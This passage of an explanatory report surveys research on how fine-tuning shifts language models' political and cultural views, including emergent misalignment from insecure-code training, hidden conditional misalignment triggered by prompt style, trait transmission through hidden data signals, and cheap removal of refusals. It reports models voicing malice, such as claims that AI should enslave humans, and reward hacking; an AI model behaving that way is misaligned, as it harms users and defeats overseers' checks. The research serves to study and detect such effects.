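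shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model

If the original model's five answers about prison sentences average 0.55 and the fine-tuned model's answers average 0.25, the shift is −0.30. The researchers average these shifts over all the prompts in a category. Breadth is the range of categories in which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is how much more the model shifts with fine-tuning than with a few of the same examples in its prompt.

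Across ten categories outside economics, right-leaning training shifted answers by an average of −0.19 and left-leaning training by +0.17. Every category moved in the expected direction. After right-leaning training, answers about criminal justice shifted most (−0.32) and those about cultural taste least (−0.13). Answers about hobbies and games, included as a control, hardly changed. The business and finance sets had about three quarters of the effect of the academic ones. The 50 workplace answers shifted the model by +0.15, about 90% of the left-leaning economics effect.

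The answers in the workplace set take clear sides on pronouns, office attendance and why women leave companies, so it is debatable whether the set's slant is incidental to its purpose, as Graham and colleagues describe it. An HR department might well write such answers, but a reader would not find them politically neutral.

Accuracy on school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original 94.6% for every model except the one trained on false food-safety answers, which fell to 78.4%. A company that checked only whether its model still worked would therefore have missed the changed opinions in the other models.

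The tone of the training data mattered as well as its content. Rewriting the right-leaning economics answers in a chatty assistant style cut the average shift by more than a third. Training on accurate food-safety answers written in a wellness-magazine tone made the model more credulous. The researchers gave it 40 messages from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as skipping chemotherapy, and scored from 0 to 1 how firmly it pushed back. Training on the wellness-style answers lowered the score from 0.74 to 0.58, while training on scientific answers to the same questions raised it to 0.82.

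### A smaller shift in an open-weight model

The researchers repeated the training on Google's open-weight Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA. Sixteen training runs took about 1.3 hours in total on one H100 processor. At the $2 an hour used earlier, each run would cost about 16 cents.

Training on right-leaning economics answers moved Gemma's score by −0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved it by +0.09. Balanced answers moved it by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning answers did, so this test shows no sign that the right-leaning content had an effect of its own. The original Gemma scored 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint, so training on balanced or right-leaning answers mostly brought it closer to the centre.

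A multiple-choice test showed clearer differences between the versions. The original Gemma picked the left-leaning option 39% of the time. This fell to 32% after balanced training and 21% after right-leaning training, and rose to 46% after left-leaning training. Bigger LoRA adapters and more passes through the data increased the shifts, so Gemma may have shifted less than OpenAI's model partly because its training was lighter. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, which makes the two models hard to compare.

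### Previewing the effect with a prompt

Before fine-tuning a model, a developer can try few-shot prompting, which means putting a few of the training examples into a prompt and seeing how the original model responds. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs and told it to continue with the same style and values on all topics. They compared its answers with those of the fine-tuned model. The figures below come from a repeat of their evaluation, so the averages differ slightly from those above.

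| Topic tested | Right: prompted | Right: fine-tuned | Left: prompted | Left: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | −0.22 | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Criminal justice | +0.11 | −0.31 | +0.19 | +0.18 |
| Environment | −0.11 | −0.22 | +0.15 | +0.19 |
| Health | +0.02 | −0.18 | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Average of ten topics outside economics | −0.01 | −0.21 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

On economics, prompting had nearly the same effect as fine-tuning. On other topics, it reproduced about three quarters of the left-leaning shift but almost none of the right-leaning one. The researchers conclude that prompting shows which way fine-tuning will move a model, but for right-leaning economics this holds on only some topics. On criminal justice, for example, the prompt moved GPT-4.1 to the left, while fine-tuning moved it well to the right.

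The preview also missed most of the effect of the wellness tone. Even on food-safety questions, prompting made the model only slightly more credulous (+0.05), while fine-tuning made it much more so (+0.47). A broad shift in the preview is a useful and nearly free warning, but fine-tuning may still cause one when the preview shows nothing. The researchers found the largest gaps where fine-tuning produced answers that safety training would normally suppress, which are the answers a developer would most want to know about.

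### From insecure code to general malice

Ideological generalisation resembles emergent misalignment, an effect discovered earlier in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. A fine-tuned version of the newer GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers about 50% of the time.

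Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class, so the code alone can't explain the change. Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, and models trained to comply with such requests didn't become broadly malicious.

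The effect also appeared in the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, including the version with only pretraining, but open-weight models vary greatly in how susceptible they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight of them on 13 datasets and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

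shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose share of bad answers rose from 20% to 60% would score 0.5. The average scores were 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.220 for Gemma 3 12B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Ministral's score may partly reflect a loss of ability, since its capability scores fell by nearly seven points.

Betley and colleagues found the effect strongest in OpenAI's most capable models, but among these eight models, size made no clear difference and the two newest changed least. These results don't establish that newer models resist the effect, because Qwen3.8 has an unusual architecture, much of which the LoRA setup left untouched, and each model had only one training run per dataset.

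### Inferring a character from the data

The leading explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a model what kind of person would write the training answers, and the model then writes as that person on every subject. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out this idea most clearly. During pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of writers and fictional characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Training on a new answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious or careless, but someone who writes the same code for a teacher who requested it is being helpful. This would explain why training on requested flaws did no wider damage.

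A mild slant could add up over many training examples. As a rough calculation, suppose each economics answer is 5% more likely to come from a conservative than from a liberal. If the answers count as independent evidence, 200 of them multiply the odds of a conservative author by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Fine-tuning makes all 200 answers more probable together, and one way to do that is to make conservative writing more probable in general, although fine-tuning doesn't perform this calculation.

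The explanation also covers cases unrelated to malice or politics. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds. According to Marks and colleagues, the model then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was last true in 1889. Bird names and the number of states have little in common, except that a writer from that time would have used the old names and counted 38 states.

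Measurements inside models support the idea. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) describes a "toxic persona" feature inside misaligned models that grows stronger during training on insecure code and is then active on unrelated questions. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes directions in a model's activations that predict, before an answer begins, whether it will be malicious, flattering or made up.

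*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers trained a model in a role, such as "Competitor", set by a text placed before each prompt. Behaviour learned in that role stayed partly confined to it. If they first trained the model to answer in that role as it normally would, behaviour learned afterwards spread much further. For reward hacking, which means exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored, their measure of confinement fell from 34.6 points to 2.0. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the default assistant directly, so on this account its effects should spread widely.

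Some findings fit the explanation less well. Graham and colleagues asked their models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork in the road. GPT-4.1 chose right 45% of the time before training, 49% after training on right-leaning economics and 36% after training on left-leaning economics. A left-wing character has no reason to turn left at a fork, so some of the spread probably comes from associations between words. Zhang, Yang and colleagues offer a more mechanical account in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025). They identified neurons that influence a model's stance on many political topics at once. Inhibiting 5% of neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread between topics by an average of 20%, which leaves most of it unexplained.

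### Sports teams that don't predict politics

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested the inferred-character explanation by fine-tuning two copies of the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. One learned from 99 examples to name teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other learned from 98 to name teams from coastal states. If a model infers the character of a typical fan from the teams it is trained to favour, the Southern copy should become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

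Terry asked both copies nine preregistered questions, such as how much they supported gay marriage or the Republican Party on a scale from 0 to 9. Both copies' answers moved away from the original model's, but in similar ways, with no clear lean left or right. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, and both also supported abortion. The original put at least 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions, while the fine-tuned copies spread theirs over several. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original almost always answered 9.

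When Terry asked the copies to explain their more extreme ratings, many replies were incoherent or contradicted the rating. One coastal reply about abortion mentioned taco ingredients. Terry suggests that the training may have taught the models to state opinions at all, or made their answers noisier. The study is therefore weak evidence that a regional identity changes a model's political opinions. It also illustrates why an experiment needs two opposed datasets. With the Southern copy alone, the lower ratings for gay marriage could easily have been mistaken for a conservative shift.

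The music experiments did separate left from right, with a similar number of examples. A likely explanation is that the music answers contain opinions and reasons, such as wanting children to hear songs without filthy lyrics, whereas a team's name gives little information about its fans.

### Why the change doesn't stay narrow

According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), Soligo and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that broad misalignment is a much easier solution for a model than misalignment on one subject, as measured by efficiency and stability. This may explain why a model trained to write insecure code or conservative economics also changes in other ways, though in principle it could learn either and change nothing else. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also looked for a narrow solution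 by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, with several schedules for the size of the training steps. None produced a model that learned the advice equally well and behaved much better on other subjects.

Restricting which layers can change works better. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open-weight models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, to give unsafe advice on one subject and tested them on others. The two rates of unsafe answers were closely related:

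Φ⁻¹(rate on other subjects) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and about 98% becomes 2. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads, and α sets the starting level. When all layers could change, different learning rates and amounts of training mostly moved the models along the same line, so settings that reduced the spread also reduced learning on the trained subject.

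Training only the last three layers lowered the slope, which reduced the spread but didn't prevent it. For models trained on medical advice and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 with the first three layers and 0.37 with the last three. If α is −1 in both cases and 98% of medical answers are unsafe, those slopes give about 60% and 40% unsafe answers on do-it-yourself. The choice of layers made no difference for flattery, which spread almost fully in every case. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test political opinions.

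### Biased judges and leading questions

GPT-4.1 was both the model under test and the judge of its own political lean, and language models tend to lean left. A constant bias in the judge would cancel out when one score is subtracted from another, but a bias that varied with tone would still distort the result. The food-safety scores suggest that tone did affect the judge. Training on the accurate answers in a wellness tone raised the "credulity" score by 0.27 on questions about hobbies and games, even though pseudoscience is unlikely to come up in answers to such questions.

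Tests without a judge support the political results. On 159 questions with two options, GPT-4.1 chose the left-leaning option 23% of the time after training on right-leaning economics, 60% after balanced economics and 84% after left-leaning economics. Graham and colleagues also compared the model's answers to 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys with those of Democrats and Republicans. The original model was closer to Democrats by 0.05 on a similarity scale. The gap shrank to 0.01 after right-leaning training and grew to 0.07 after left-leaning training. Both tests force a choice, which can create an apparent lean, but that doesn't explain why the answers moved in the same political direction as the training data.

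The measured size of emergent misalignment depends more heavily on the judge. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that claims about this and similar failures need stronger evidence. Domingues and colleagues report that Gupta and Nutter's team found misalignment rates shifted substantially when different judges or cut-offs scored the same answers.

Leading questions are a more serious problem for the most alarming results. The researchers used 85 prompts meant to draw out hard-right views, some of which presented a bigoted claim as common ground. On a scale of extremity from 0 to 1, the original GPT-4.1 scored 0.09, while the models trained on right-leaning economics and on balanced economics both scored 0.28. This result is therefore not evidence of an effect from right-leaning data in particular.

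Eight neutral questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?" gave clearer evidence. The original model and the one trained on balanced economics never gave an extreme reply in 160 attempts each. The rate of extreme replies was 28% after training on right-leaning economics, 51% after conservative musical taste and 69% after false food-safety advice. These rates are imprecise because there were only eight questions (the range for right-leaning economics is 7% to 48%), but leading questions can't explain them. The rate was only 1% after left-leaning economics and 0% after the workplace data, but seven of the eight questions were about ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people or women, where extreme left-wing views may be less likely to appear.

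### Artificially uniform data

Every answer in these datasets leans the same way, which is rarely true of a real company's records. To vary the data, Graham and colleagues mixed the 200 economics answers with 200 neutral ones about programming and everyday tasks. The left-leaning shift halved, from about +0.20 to +0.10, but remained significant in all ten categories. The right-leaning shift nearly disappeared, shrinking to −0.02, and remained significant in only two. Graham and colleagues suggest that right-leaning training works against GPT-4.1's existing lean, so its effect weakens more when neutral answers are added.

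Dilution can also hide a change instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. On the usual open questions, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers were harmful. When instructed to put its answers into a code template, it gave harmful answers 22.3% of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was poisonous fish recipes and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model responded normally to someone bored on a road trip, but gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time to someone bored on a fishing trip.

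Nobody seems to have run the same test on diluted political data. If the result is similar, the model trained on the mixed right-leaning economics data could look neutral on general questions and still lean right when a question resembles an economics exam. To detect this, a developer would need to test the model with prompts in the style of the training data as well as ordinary ones.

A dataset written by a model might carry more than its visible content. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* shows that training on number sequences from a misaligned model can pass on the misalignment, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues avoided this problem by using human answers from a chemistry forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and training on the most upvoted ones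 did too, to a lesser degree. Human-written data can therefore cause broad misalignment, although some of the effect may come from fine-tuning in general rather than from bad answers.

Superficial features of a dataset can also mislead researchers. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made Qwen2.5-14B misaligned with bad financial advice and then seemed to repair it with only 40 good examples. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths. The economics experiments are less prone to this problem because the left- and right-leaning sets share the same questions and academic style.

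## Changing a model's cultural values

Fine-tuning an open-weight model to answer surveys more like people in a chosen country can cost less than a dollar in computing, but the results are far less reliable than those of removing refusals. Training that moved one model's answers closer to those of Americans also moved them further from those of Chinese respondents. Models that learn a country's typical answers tend to lose the range of opinion within it. There is also little evidence that a model that answers surveys like people in a country will judge, write or advise like them.

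### Where models start

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the prompt named no country, all of them landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries and furthest from African and Islamic ones. The models scored similarly on self-expression values, such as tolerance of foreigners and support for gender equality, but differed more in how secular their answers were.

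The map rests on ten survey items: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, and two short indexes of post-materialism and personal autonomy. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, rebuilt it by averaging each country's answers, putting the items on a common scale and applying principal component analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the ten answers on which countries differ most (PC1), then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences (PC2). Two formulas turn these into map coordinates:

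x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A model's answers go through the same steps. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the official map differs slightly because it scores individual respondents first and then averages their scores within each country. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), the two axes capture about 71% of the variation between societies, so the map leaves out more than a quarter of it.

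Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be given a position, and all ten, including the Chinese models, fell in the self-expressive half. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 2026, was much nearer the middle than GPT-4o (1.28 against 3.66 on the self-expression axis). The other models date from 2023 and 2024, so the study can't show whether other flagship models released since then also lean self-expressive.

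These positions are also imprecise. Asking the same questions in a friendlier or more combative tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.4 map units, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen 2.5 3B by only 0.1. For each model and question, Nguyen and Ahmad added the spread across random seeds to the spread across rewordings. This total exceeded the spread between models in 42% of cases. That figure is probably too high, because independent errors partly cancel. Two independent spreads of 0.6 combine to about 0.85, but adding them gives 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise with differences between models, not between countries. A test too noisy to distinguish GPT-4o from Mistral may still distinguish both from Jordan.

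Refusals also complicate the measurement. Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model adapted to Arabic, refused the one on national pride, so neither has a position on the map. Fine-tuning that only removed refusals would give such a model a position, and someone could easily mistake that for a cultural change.

### Prompts and soft prompts

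The cheapest way to change a model's cultural stance is to name a country in the prompt. Doing so cut GPT-4o's average distance from 107 countries and territories from 2.42 to 1.57, which is still about as far as the model's default position is from Uruguay. Tao and colleagues found that it brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries and GPT-4 Turbo closer to 81%. Several of the countries that GPT-4o moved furthest away from were ones it already resembled, such as Finland and Switzerland, perhaps because naming a country leads the model to exaggerate what sets that country apart. But GPT-4o also moved away from Taiwan, which was not close to begin with, and the distance grew from 2.40 to 3.94.

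The next step is to put some of the country's survey answers in the prompt. *Self-Alignment* (Choenni and Shutova, 2025) tested this with 237 two-option questions that Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein had adapted from the World Values Survey. Llama 3 8B did not consistently give the American majority's answer on 117 of them. The researchers then placed five other questions, with the majority's answers, before each of these. When they chose the five most similar in wording, Llama's answers improved on 73% of the 117, and the error usually shrank by 80% to 100%. Mistral 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro did about as well, while Command R improved on 65%.

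The method needs no training, but the test overstates how well it works. The researchers retested only questions that a model had got at least partly wrong, so some answers would have improved by chance, and any right answers that became wrong were not counted. A model that has just read that friends are important to Americans also has a strong hint about how important family is to them.

In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) used a computer search to find a soft prompt, a short run of inputs made of numbers rather than words and placed before the user's question. Ten of these inputs give Llama 3.1 8B 40,960 adjustable numbers, and the model's weights don't change. The goal was to match a country's six scores on a survey by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, which cover traits such as individualism. The scores can be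 calculated only after the model has answered the whole survey, so ordinary training, which corrects a model answer by answer, doesn't work. The researchers instead worked with a set of seven candidate prompts. In each of up to 50 rounds, they mixed and altered the prompts and kept the better ones.

They tried this with four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. The average gap between the model's scores and the country's shrank for 15 of the 16 pairs of model and country. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, it fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. But the search was optimising this measure. On the World Values Survey, which the search did not use, handwritten cultural examples in the prompt gave a smaller error than the soft prompts for 9 of the 16 pairs, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Each search took about 24 hours on one A100 processor,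 or $48 at the $2 an hour used earlier, so soft prompts reduce the data needed but not the computing.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 separately for nine cultures, each defined by a language, for $6 per model. They started from just 50 questions from the World Values Survey. For example, the "English" model was trained to answer "disagree" to the statement that men make better political leaders, and the "Arabic" model was trained to answer "strongly agree". Fifty examples gave uneven results, so the researchers used GPT-4 to produce about 500 paraphrases of the questions and kept the answers the same. 1,000 paraphrases worked less well than 500.

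The fine-tuned models scored 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 on average over 59 test sets. The same method improved the open-weight Llama-2 70B by 2.17%. In most of these tests, the model has to spot offensive language, hate speech or spam, and it isn't obvious why learning a country's view of political leaders should help. Fine-tuning may have helped by making the model give a definite answer more often. Li and colleagues note that the original GPT-3.5 sometimes said it couldn't judge a sentence without context, which counts as a failure on these tests.

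A later study, *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025), supports this explanation. It applied the method to newer open-weight models and ten cultures. On similar tests, the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100. The post-trained version, which is the one people use, fell from 30.0 to 28.0 (or 29.6, by a second figure in the paper), even though its share of unusable replies dropped from 21.2% to 10.8%. Survey training had taught it to answer in the required form, but its judgement of what each culture finds offensive seems, if anything, to have got worse.

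The models also failed to specialise in the cultures they were trained on. If survey training taught a model about Korea, the Korean version should do best on Korean tests. Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each version's score on its own culture's tests by the best score any version got on them. For Llama, this ratio averaged 0.76, so a version trained for a culture scored, on average, about three quarters as high as the best version on that culture's tests.

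### Adding norms and narratives

Survey answers give a model a number but no situation to apply it to, so the same researchers added Wikipedia articles about each culture, or NormAd, a collection of social norms with everyday examples, such as how to show respect to elders at a formal gathering.

| Model | Training data | Spotting offensive text | Distinctiveness | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
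| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey | 29.6 | 0.76 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Norms | 38.4 | 0.85 | 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Survey and norms | 40.9 | 0.89 | 50.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey | 39.2 | 0.81 | 45.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Norms | 37.1 | 0.79 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Survey and norms | 40.0 | 0.83 | 55.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Survey | 48.1 | 0.92 | 68.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Norms | 48.3 | 0.91 | 65.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Survey and norms | 47.7 | 0.94 | 67.5 |

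Adding norms to the survey data made Llama much better at spotting offensive text but hardly changed the other two models. It also raised general-knowledge scores by about 8 points for Llama and 10 for Gemma. When trained on norms alone, Llama and Gemma scored below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because they stopped answering in the required format. More text did not always help, since adding Wikipedia to the survey and norms lowered distinctiveness to between 0.73 and 0.86.

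Small differences in the distinctiveness score are hard to trust, because ten identical models would all tie for best on every test and get a perfect 1.0. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean either that its versions specialised well or that they barely differed.

### The average and the spread

A country's average answer can describe almost nobody in it. Suppose a survey asks how important religion is, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (very), and compare two models with a divided country:

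| Answer | Country | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 4 | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

Judged by the average, Model A is perfect. To compare the whole distributions, researchers often use the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other:

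distance = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ |F(k) − G(k)|

Here n is the number of options, F(k) is the share of people who answered k or lower, G(k) is the same share for the model, and the sum runs from k = 1 to n − 1. For the country, the running totals are 40%, 50% and 60%. For Model A they are 0%, 50% and 100%, so the gaps are 0.4, 0 and 0.4, and the distance is 0.8 / 3, or 0.27. For Model B they are 50%, 60% and 70%, so each gap is 0.1, and the distance is 0.3 / 3, or 0.10. Model B is therefore much closer to people's answers, even though its average is wrong.

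A real model, Gemma 3 12B, behaved much like Model A. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three open-weight models how important God is on a scale from 1 to 10. Each model answered 100 times as each of 63 personas, defined by country, sex, age and education. For American personas, Gemma almost always said 7, close to the American average of 6.7. But 39% of Americans answered 10, and a second cluster answered 1. Gemma's distance was 0.29, so its answers were off by about 2.6 points on average.

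### Fine-tuning on the worst-matched groups

The same study then used LoRA to try to correct the worst cases in Bielik 11B, a Polish model whose five worst-matched groups were all American, and Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model whose five worst-matched groups were all Chinese. The training data were each group's most common answers to about 200 non-religious survey questions, giving 1,180 examples for Bielik and 1,003 for Qwen. On one processor, training took 14 minutes for Bielik and 5 for Qwen, and cost about 45 and 16 cents. The table shows the change in distance between each model's answers about God and people's answers, so a negative figure is an improvement.

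| Group tested | Bielik, trained on American answers | Qwen, trained on Chinese answers |
|---|---|---|
| The five groups in training | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other Americans | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Slovaks | −10.4% | +1.6% |
| Other Chinese | +50.2% | +27.6% |

All five of Bielik's target groups improved, but after fine-tuning the five groups it did worst on were all older Chinese people. Gains and losses across the 58 groups outside the training data offset each other enough that the overall change wasn't statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that total would have missed the losses.

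Bielik improved on a question it hadn't trained on, which Czolgowski and Iyasele see as a sign that it learned something transferable about Americans. But it may only have learned to give higher numbers. Its answers rose for every country, which brought them closer to those of religious Americans and Slovaks and further from those of secular Chinese respondents. Qwen's answers for older Chinese men also rose, even though it had trained on Chinese data, and that is hard to explain as cultural learning. The researchers suspect that Qwen's smaller size and earlier post-training are responsible. With two models and a single test question, neither explanation is well established.

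### Flattened opinions

In another September 2026 study, *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang tested directly whether fine-tuning makes a model's answers less varied. They fine-tuned six open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on 24,324 examples, taken from the answers of 20 people in each of 14 countries to 31 survey questions. The models then had to predict the answers of 80 other people per country, given each person's age, sex, education, class and region. The study measured alignment, which is the average similarity between the model's answers and the real ones, out of 100, and diversity, which is how much the model's answers differ between people from different countries.

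Alignment rose in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points. Diversity, which ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training, fell below 11, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. Before training, the models chose the most popular human answer about 40% of the time. Afterwards, most chose it more than half the time, slightly more often than people do. The number of different answers they gave to a question fell from above 2 to between 1.1 and 1.7, while people gave 3.6.

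Part of this drop probably comes from the test, because the researchers always took the model's most probable answer. If 60% of every group would say yes, a model that had learned this exactly would answer yes every time and score zero for diversity. Personal details also rarely change the most probable answer. Hu and Collier, cited by Czolgowski and Iyasele, found that such details explain less than 10% of the variation in people's answers on most subjective tasks. Sampling the models' answers in proportion to their probabilities would show how much variety they had really lost.

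The test can't explain all the results, though. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models always said "not very much". "Somewhat" would have scored better, because an answer given by more than half of people always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that "not very much" is a safe choice because it is a middle option close to most people's answers.

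Fine-tuning can make a model match smaller groups less well even when its average alignment improves. Qwen 2.5 7B's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 for the group of Nigerians that the models matched worst. Alignment with this group fell in three of the six models and rose slightly in the other three. When the researchers left Americans and Australians out of the training data, it fell in all six.

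Other studies remove minority views while preparing the training data. Li and colleagues averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq to represent Arabic culture, and from Mexico and Argentina to represent Spanish-speaking culture. Choenni and Shutova kept only the majority answer to each question. Such data leaves out the views of a secular Jordanian or a religious Swede, and a model trained on it may answer these users as if they agreed with most of their compatriots. Masoud and colleagues recommend using several prompts for each country and having local people review them.

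### From survey answers to behaviour

Fine-tuning on surveys assumes that attitudes predict behaviour. Li and colleagues justify this with a 1981 work by the psychologists Fazio and Zanna on when people's attitudes match their behaviour. Adilazuarda and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that the two often don't match. The work is about people, so neither reading necessarily holds for language models.

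The evidence is strongest on judging, where survey training brought little improvement to the post-trained Llama. To test writing, Li and colleagues had Gemini Pro compare answers to 65 open-ended questions, and its choices favoured the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 over the original for eight of nine cultures. The margin was widest for Korean, the one culture with no clear improvement on the detection tests. A model can therefore improve on one measure of cultural fit but not on another, although Gemini's choices may only reflect the fine-tuned models' more direct style.

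A soft prompt that brings a model's survey answers closer to a country's can still make its written answers suit that country less well. Masoud and colleagues tried 15 settings in their search for soft prompts targeting China, and had three OpenAI models judge whether the written answers suited China better than the original model's did. A score of 50 means no difference. The setting with the best survey fit, a gap of 12.5 points, scored 10, while two settings with gaps of 20 and 24 points each scored 80. The other scores lay between 62 and 78 and showed no clear relation to survey fit, so the score of 10 looks like an isolated failure, but choosing a prompt by survey fit would have selected it.

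*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better test, placing models on the same cultural map by their choices in short scenarios instead of their answers to the survey. This is closer to everyday use, but choosing between set options is still different from advising someone whose parents disapprove of a marriage. Neither Li and colleagues nor Masoud and colleagues asked people from the countries concerned to read the models' answers.

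### Compared with removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals and changing its cultural values have similar computing costs. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals for less than 20 cents, and Bielik's cultural training cost about 45 cents. But the cultural training used far more examples and had less effect. Ten examples were enough for GPT-3.5, while more than a thousand moved Bielik about a sixth of the way towards its target groups. A similar number moved Qwen in the wrong direction.

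Refusals are probably easier to change than cultural values because training has to shift the response to every harmful request in the same way. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the opening words of its answer and on one direction in its activations. A country's values are hundreds of separate distributions of answers, and a change that is right for one question or group can be wrong for another. Nobody has found a single "Jordanian" direction that would shift them all correctly, and the failures described here suggest that finding one is unlikely.

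Fine-tuning is also worth paying for only if it works better than naming the country in the prompt, which costs nothing. It improved Bielik's results beyond those from a prompt that already described the person, so it can add something, but a developer should measure the prompt alone first. The 45 cents for Bielik and $6 for CultureLLM cover only the training, not the work of people who know the country well enough to write realistic norms.

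## Retraining Chinese open models to answer politically sensitive questions

Some Chinese open-weight models won't discuss certain subjects in Chinese politics, or discuss them only in official phrases. At least two projects have retrained such models to answer. The American search company Perplexity made R1 1776 from DeepSeek-R1 in February 2025, and Imperial College London and Thomson Reuters made Snowdon from Alibaba's Qwen in 2026. Both teams report success on their own tests. But some refusals came back when other researchers compressed a version of R1 1776, and the larger Snowdon model did much worse than the original Qwen on tests of safety and reliability.

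### Refusals, denials and stock answers

The description of Snowdon's smaller version on the hosting site FriendliAI lists three forms of the behaviour: outright refusal, denial of documented facts and formulaic deflection. They amount to a double standard, in which a model may discuss one region's politics candidly but deflect comparable questions about another, even purely factual ones. A tester has to ask matched questions about different countries to distinguish this from general caution, such as declining to judge any head of government.

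Counting refusals misses answers that follow the official Chinese position, because it scores them as successes. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, studied the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On sensitive topics, it often left the reasoning empty. In a set of 300 responses, half of them refusals, 96% of the refusals had empty reasoning, but only 60% of the responses with empty reasoning were refusals. The others included short harmless answers and longer ones that followed the official position. When the researchers forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless questions, it refused only three, so the empty reasoning is probably a symptom of the behaviour and not its main cause.

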